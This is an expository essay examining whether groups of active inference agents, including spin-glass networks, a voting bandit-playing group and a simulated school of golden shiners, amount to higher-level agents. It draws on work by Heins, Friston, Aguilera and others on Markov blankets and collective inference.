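Heins and colleagues mention two changes that can destroy additivity. One is to give the agent a separate hidden state for each neighbour, as in an earlier model where each agent had beliefs about what each of its neighbours believed. They don't specify how such an agent would choose its spin. Suppose it picks one neighbour at random and samples from its belief about that neighbour's hidden state. With three neighbours and γ = 2, it goes up with probability 0.98 if all three are up and 0.66 if two are.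 If a Boltzmann machine unit with equal weights and no bias matched the first probability, its second would be 0.79.

On a square lattice, the rules of such agents aren't compatible. How much one neighbour affects an agent depends on the other neighbours' states, but those neighbours can't see each other, so their own rules can't reflect this. The group therefore no longer strictly samples from a posterior. The error can be tiny, though. If γ is 0.5 instead of 2, the probabilities with two of three neighbours up are 0.577 for the agent and 0.583 for the matching Boltzmann unit.

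The other change is a likelihood that doesn't factorise into one term per neighbour. Suppose three agents all watch one another, and each takes z = +1 to mean that its two neighbours tend to match and z = −1 that they tend to differ. Each agent goes up with probability 0.73 if its neighbours match and 0.27 if they differ. These rules are compatible, and the joint distribution is proportional to exp(0.5 σ₁σ₂σ₃).

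In this group, an odd number of agents is up 73% of the time, although any two agents agree only 50% of the time. A Boltzmann machine with only these three units can't reproduce this, because its energy contains only single spins and pairs. The group still performs inference, because when two agents are held fixed, the third samples from the correct posterior under the three-way model. This depends on all three using the same kind of model. If only one agent used the three-way model and the other two ignored everybody, no joint distribution would fit all three agents' rules.

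### Too little randomness or too little time

A group can formally satisfy all three conditions and still be useless for inference if each agent always takes its most likely action. If such agents take turns, no action raises the group's energy, so the group gets stuck in a local energy minimum.

For instance, suppose a single link joins two trios of agents, and the members of each trio all watch one another. If one trio is up and the other is down, every agent agrees with most of its neighbours, so without noise none of them ever changes, even though the group's energy would be lower if all six agreed. Spisak and Friston make a similar point about their own network, which without noise would settle into a single and possibly poor attractor. If agents update simultaneously, two that disagree and always copy each other will swap spins forever.

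Agents that do sample will eventually escape, but this can take an extremely long time. Consider ten agents that all watch one another, with γ = 0.5 and no prior leanings. Each agent should be up half the time. But the agents change one at a time, so the group has to pass through an even split to get from a majority up to a majority down, and it spends fewer than two updates in a billion there. If you started with everyone up and watched for a million updates, you would almost certainly conclude that each agent was nearly always up.

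That example has only two groups of likely configurations, and both are easy to identify. A true spin glass can have a great many, separated by energy barriers, because its couplings conflict. *Instability of frozen-in states in synchronous Hebbian neural networks* (2008) notes that the dynamics of spin-glass-like models "may be very slow". When the precisions are high, the stationary distribution concentrates on the lowest-energy configurations. Finding those is NP-hard for spin glasses in general, and no known method is fast for every set of couplings. The group's long-run frequencies can therefore match the posterior exactly but take too long to measure in practice.

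Symmetric precisions may make a network take longer to move between attractors. Spisak and Friston suggest that the circulation from asymmetric couplings could carry the network from one to another without climbing the barrier between them, though they haven't established how much time this would save.

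## Does the result make the group an agent?

Heins and colleagues answer no. They write that the group "is better described as a passive agent", meaning one that estimates hidden states but does not act on them. They add that their result "actually conflicts with claims" that systems are active inference processes "all the way down", since only the lower level of their network contains active inference agents.

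"Observer" would fit better than "passive agent", because agents normally act. When you hold the first spin in the three-agent chain fixed, the other two agents can't change it, so the group has an observation but no action. The group has no preferences either. Each member prefers to match its own hidden state z, but the group's energy function only determines how probable each configuration is, and doesn't rank the consequences of anything the group might do. The group also has no outside world, because the hidden states it infers are its own members' spins.

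Adding an environment to the model is hard because a Boltzmann machine's couplings must be symmetric. Suppose the third agent's spin controls a lamp's switch, and the first agent, now free, sees whether the lamp is on. The lamp fits into the Boltzmann machine only if it also responds to the first agent and the third agent also responds to it. The lamp is then a fourth spin in a ring, and only its label makes it the environment. If influence runs only one way, from the switch to the lamp to the first agent, the couplings are asymmetric, and no Boltzmann machine describes the group and the lamp together.

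If the lamp changed slowly, the agents would mostly avoid this problem, because they could settle into the right posterior between changes. But the third agent would still set the switch based on its guess about the second agent. Neither the third agent nor the group would compare what happens when the lamp is on with what happens when it is off.

### The conditional version of the claim

This counts against the view that groups of active inference agents must form a higher-level agent. It does much less damage to the view that they do so under certain conditions. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out three such conditions, because he wants engineers to be able to build large active inference systems, such as a robot football team, out of smaller ones:

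- E1, a collective blanket: agents influence one another only through their blanket states, and the states facing outwards separate the inside of the group from the outside world.
- E2, separated timescales: inference within each agent is faster than the interaction between agents, so that averaging over the fast changes leaves a few slow variables that describe the group.
- E3, a collective steady state: the group and its surroundings together settle into a stable probability distribution, though not one at thermodynamic equilibrium.

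The spin network meets the first half of E1, because an agent's belief affects the others only through its spin, which they can see. The network as a whole fails the second half, since it has no outside and therefore no outward-facing states. A defender of the conditional claim can say that the network was never a candidate for agency, so its passivity is not a counterexample.

You could instead treat one part of a larger network as the group and the rest as its world. If connected agents assign each other equal precisions and update one at a time, an exact Markov blanket separates the two. In the three-agent chain, for example, the outer agents' spins are independent once you know the middle agent's spin. But any patch of a square lattice has such a blanket, so having one does little to show that a group is an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, likewise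 denies that every system with a Markov blanket is autonomous or an agent.

The blanket can also disappear when precisions are unequal or agents update simultaneously. Suppose one agent ignores everybody and two others each follow it with a precision of 1, updating one at a time in random order. Each follower matches the leader 69% of the time. If the leader's present spin were a blanket between the followers, they would agree with each other 57% of the time. They actually agree about 65% of the time, because both may still be copying a spin that the leader has since changed. With simultaneous updating and equal precisions, in the three-agent chain with γ = 0.5 and nobody held fixed, the outer two agree 61% of the time whatever the middle agent's spin is, whereas independent spins would agree 50%.

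E2 holds only in a trivial sense. Each agent computes its belief instantly, so its inference is faster than its interactions, but the group's generative model describes the same spins as the members' models, and those spins change at the same pace in both. Heins and colleagues never average anything into slower variables. Some networks have such a variable, such as the overall majority in a strongly coupled group, but the 2022 result does not depend on it.

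The network comes closer to meeting E3. Its steady state is the Boltzmann distribution, but with random-order updating this is an equilibrium, with no net circulation between configurations. Equilibrium is mathematically simpler, so this matters less for the derivation than for the comparison with living things, which consume energy to stay as they are. The derivation also fits spins poorly because it assumes states that change continuously under random noise, while spins jump between two values.

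Even if a group met all three conditions, describing its behaviour as inference would be an interpretation. De Vries shows that the group's states would tend to move towards more probable configurations. He says of single agents that reading such movement as inference "is not forced by the dynamics themselves", and the same must be true of a group.

### How common are blankets?

E1 was already disputed. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley, who wrote the spin glass paper with Conor Heins, disagreed with him about it.

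Friston's early argument assumed that a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, also creates a statistical boundary, or Markov blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested this on about the simplest systems that can be out of equilibrium, with linear dynamics, weak couplings and random noise. They found that the blanket exists only for a very narrow range of parameters. Influence travels from inside to outside and back, leaving correlations between the two that the boundary's present state doesn't account for. Systems with blankets need a symmetry between perception and action that Aguilera and his co-authors consider highly unusual in living things.

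Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accepted that a physical boundary doesn't guarantee a blanket and worked out when it produces one. In the standard arrangement, a system with a Gaussian steady state has a blanket when a certain sum of products is zero. Each product is the circulating flow between an outside state and a sensory state, multiplied by the statistical dependence between that sensory state and an inside state. If both kinds of link are local, as they might be among particles or animals that interact only with near neighbours, nearly every product in a large system is zero. Blankets would therefore be common in such systems, even if they are rare among small systems with arbitrary couplings.

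So the disagreement is mostly about which systems are typical, which can't be settled by algebra. Aguilera, Buckley and Heins then worked together on two examples in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). The first was networks of six spins in which the inside and outside had no direct links. The blanket was exact when the couplings were uniform but failed when they were random and asymmetric, and the failure tended to be larger the further the network was from equilibrium. The second example, a pair of coupled chaotic systems, had no blanket. The researchers described the idea that blankets would hold better in larger systems as speculation, since all their examples had six variables.

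The multiscale claim is supposed to cover living things, which are far from equilibrium. This is awkward because the spin networks with reliable Markov blankets are the ones at equilibrium.

### A group that votes

In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), including Heins and Friston, gave a group a world, a way to act on it and preferences about the outcome, all of which the spin network lacks. The group plays a three-armed bandit, a game in which each arm pays out with a fixed probability, here 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A sensory agent copies each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents. Each internal agent performs active inference and votes for an arm. An active agent then picks an arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. The internal agents know the win rates from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

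Waade and colleagues then studied the group as psychologists study a person in an experiment, recording only what it observed and chose. They fitted the internal agents' model to this record and estimated one parameter, the action precision α, which sets how decisive an agent is. At zero the agent chooses at random, at 1 it matches probabilities, and at high values it almost always takes the action it rates best. In a preliminary check, the method recovered α well between 0 and 1. Above 1, the choices are so consistent that the estimates cluster around 2 or 4 whatever the true value is.

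When all the internal agents had the same α, the group had that α too. The voting rule nearly guarantees this. If every member picks the best arm 60% of the time, an active agent that follows vote shares will also pick it 60% of the time.

When α differed between members, the group's α rose with their average, but less than proportionally. Waade and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a few very decisive members pulled the average up, leaving most members below it. Estimates also varied less from run to run in larger groups.

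In the third experiment, the active agent always chose the arm with the most votes. The group's α then climbed much faster than its members', especially in large groups, and soon became too high to estimate. A group that chooses this way can be far more decisive than any of its members. Suppose each of 100 members picks the best arm half the time and each of the other two arms a quarter of the time. The group would pick the best arm 50% of the time if it chose arms in proportion to their votes, but more than 99% of the time if it always chose the arm with the most votes.

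Finally, when the members had different preferences about the two outcomes, the group's α dropped sharply because their votes cancelled out. The fitted α is easy to misread here, because the group can look like one indecisive agent even when each member has clear preferences. Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preferences behaves like one with a very low α, so behaviour alone can't show which description is right.

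These experiments give the first direct comparison of a group's fitted model with its members' models, but they don't show that a group becomes an agent. Waade and colleagues placed the agents inside a blanket by hand and did not separate the timescales. They also fitted only one family of models, and their procedure would have produced an α for almost anything that received wins and losses and picked arms. They acknowledge that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment.

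They also leave open whether the free energy under a group's model equals the sum of its members' free energies. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, studied a related quantity, expected free energy, which agents use to choose actions. In simulated games between active inference agents, they found that it is "not necessarily minimised at the aggregate level", so members can each choose well by their own measure and still do badly as a group.

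### Fish that don't infer

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated a flock of active inference agents and used measures from information theory to argue that the flock has joint agency and collective knowledge. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, objects that such measures don't identify the flock's generative model. He proposes an explicit model for a group whose members do no inference.

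The group is a simulated school of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water, based on a 2013 model by Berdahl and colleagues. Each fish swims faster in lighter water and slower in darker water. It also turns towards its neighbours, lines up with them and avoids collisions. No fish can tell which way the water gets darker, but the school still finds and follows moving patches of shade.

The missing information is in the fish's speeds. If one of two fish is slower, the water is probably darker on its side, so the difference in their speeds measures the darkness gradient along the line between them. Measuring the gradient at right angles to that line takes a third fish off to one side. Heins turns this into a likelihood, the probability of the speeds in one part of the school given a darkness gradient. He computes a posterior for each of four overlapping patches, then combines the posteriors,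 giving more weight to the more precise ones. A second part of the model predicts the school's next heading from its previous one and the combined estimate.

Heins ran 64 simulations at each of seven group sizes, from 4 fish to 256. He scored the estimated direction by its cosine with the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.97 for 64 fish, equivalent to an error of about 14 degrees, but 0.54 for 256 fish, or about 57 degrees. A large school covers water in which the gradient points in different directions, so a single estimate for the whole school means less. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish in the 64-fish schools, the cosine fell to about 0.01, which is good evidence that the information is in which fish swim at which speeds and where.

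The posterior's uncertainty is less convincing. If it were accurate, the squared error divided by the posterior variance would average 1. Within patches, this ratio passed 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128, so the variance was much too small. Combining patches made this problem worse. In a separate check on 64-fish schools, the region that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time did so only 47% of the time. One reason is that the patches overlap, so the calculation counts some fish twice, but assigning each fish to only one patch raised the figure only to 53%.

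Heins also asked whether the model explains why larger schools spend more of their time in the dark. For each group size, he calculated the average cosine between the predicted heading and the true gradient, then fitted a straight line to predict the school's exposure to darkness from that average. The fit was close, with an R² of about 0.90. But he had used the same simulations to choose among 20 versions of the model, and this fit made up 30% of the selection score, so the R² is probably too high. Heins calls for fresh simulations with the model held fixed.

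A more basic worry is that Heins, rather than the fish, computes the posterior. An outside observer can use the fish's positions and speeds to work out many things that play no part in what the school does. Heins proposes a test that compares two ways of getting the school's next belief. The first is to run the simulation for one step from the school's current state and read off the belief that the new state encodes. The second is to read off the belief from the current state and update it by the proposed inference rule. If the school carries out the inference, the two methods should give approximately the same belief, including after disturbances. The test requires a physical quantity in the school that stores the belief from one moment to the next, and Heins has not yet identified one, so it remains a hypothesis that the school infers anything.

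The school is still a better candidate for agency than the spin network, because it has an outside world and moves through it. It is less clear whether the school has preferences. Heins shows that his heading rule has the same form as minimising expected free energy with a preference for low light, but only under conditions he has not checked. He also added the preference for the dark to the group's model, as the fish themselves only change speed.

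Comparing the fish school with the 2022 result distinguishes inference by the members from inference by the group, which the multiscale claim conflates. Every member of the spin network infers and acts, but the group is still not an agent, so inference by the members isn't sufficient for a group agent. If Heins is right about the school, it isn't necessary for group inference either. An ordinary Boltzmann machine already shows that it isn't necessary, since the network infers even though its units hold no beliefs. The school would add inference about something outside the group.

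Heins's 2026 paper lists the spin glass result among studies that analyse a collective "as an emergent active inference agent", although he and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that the group was not one. The earlier description is more accurate, because the network has no way to act.
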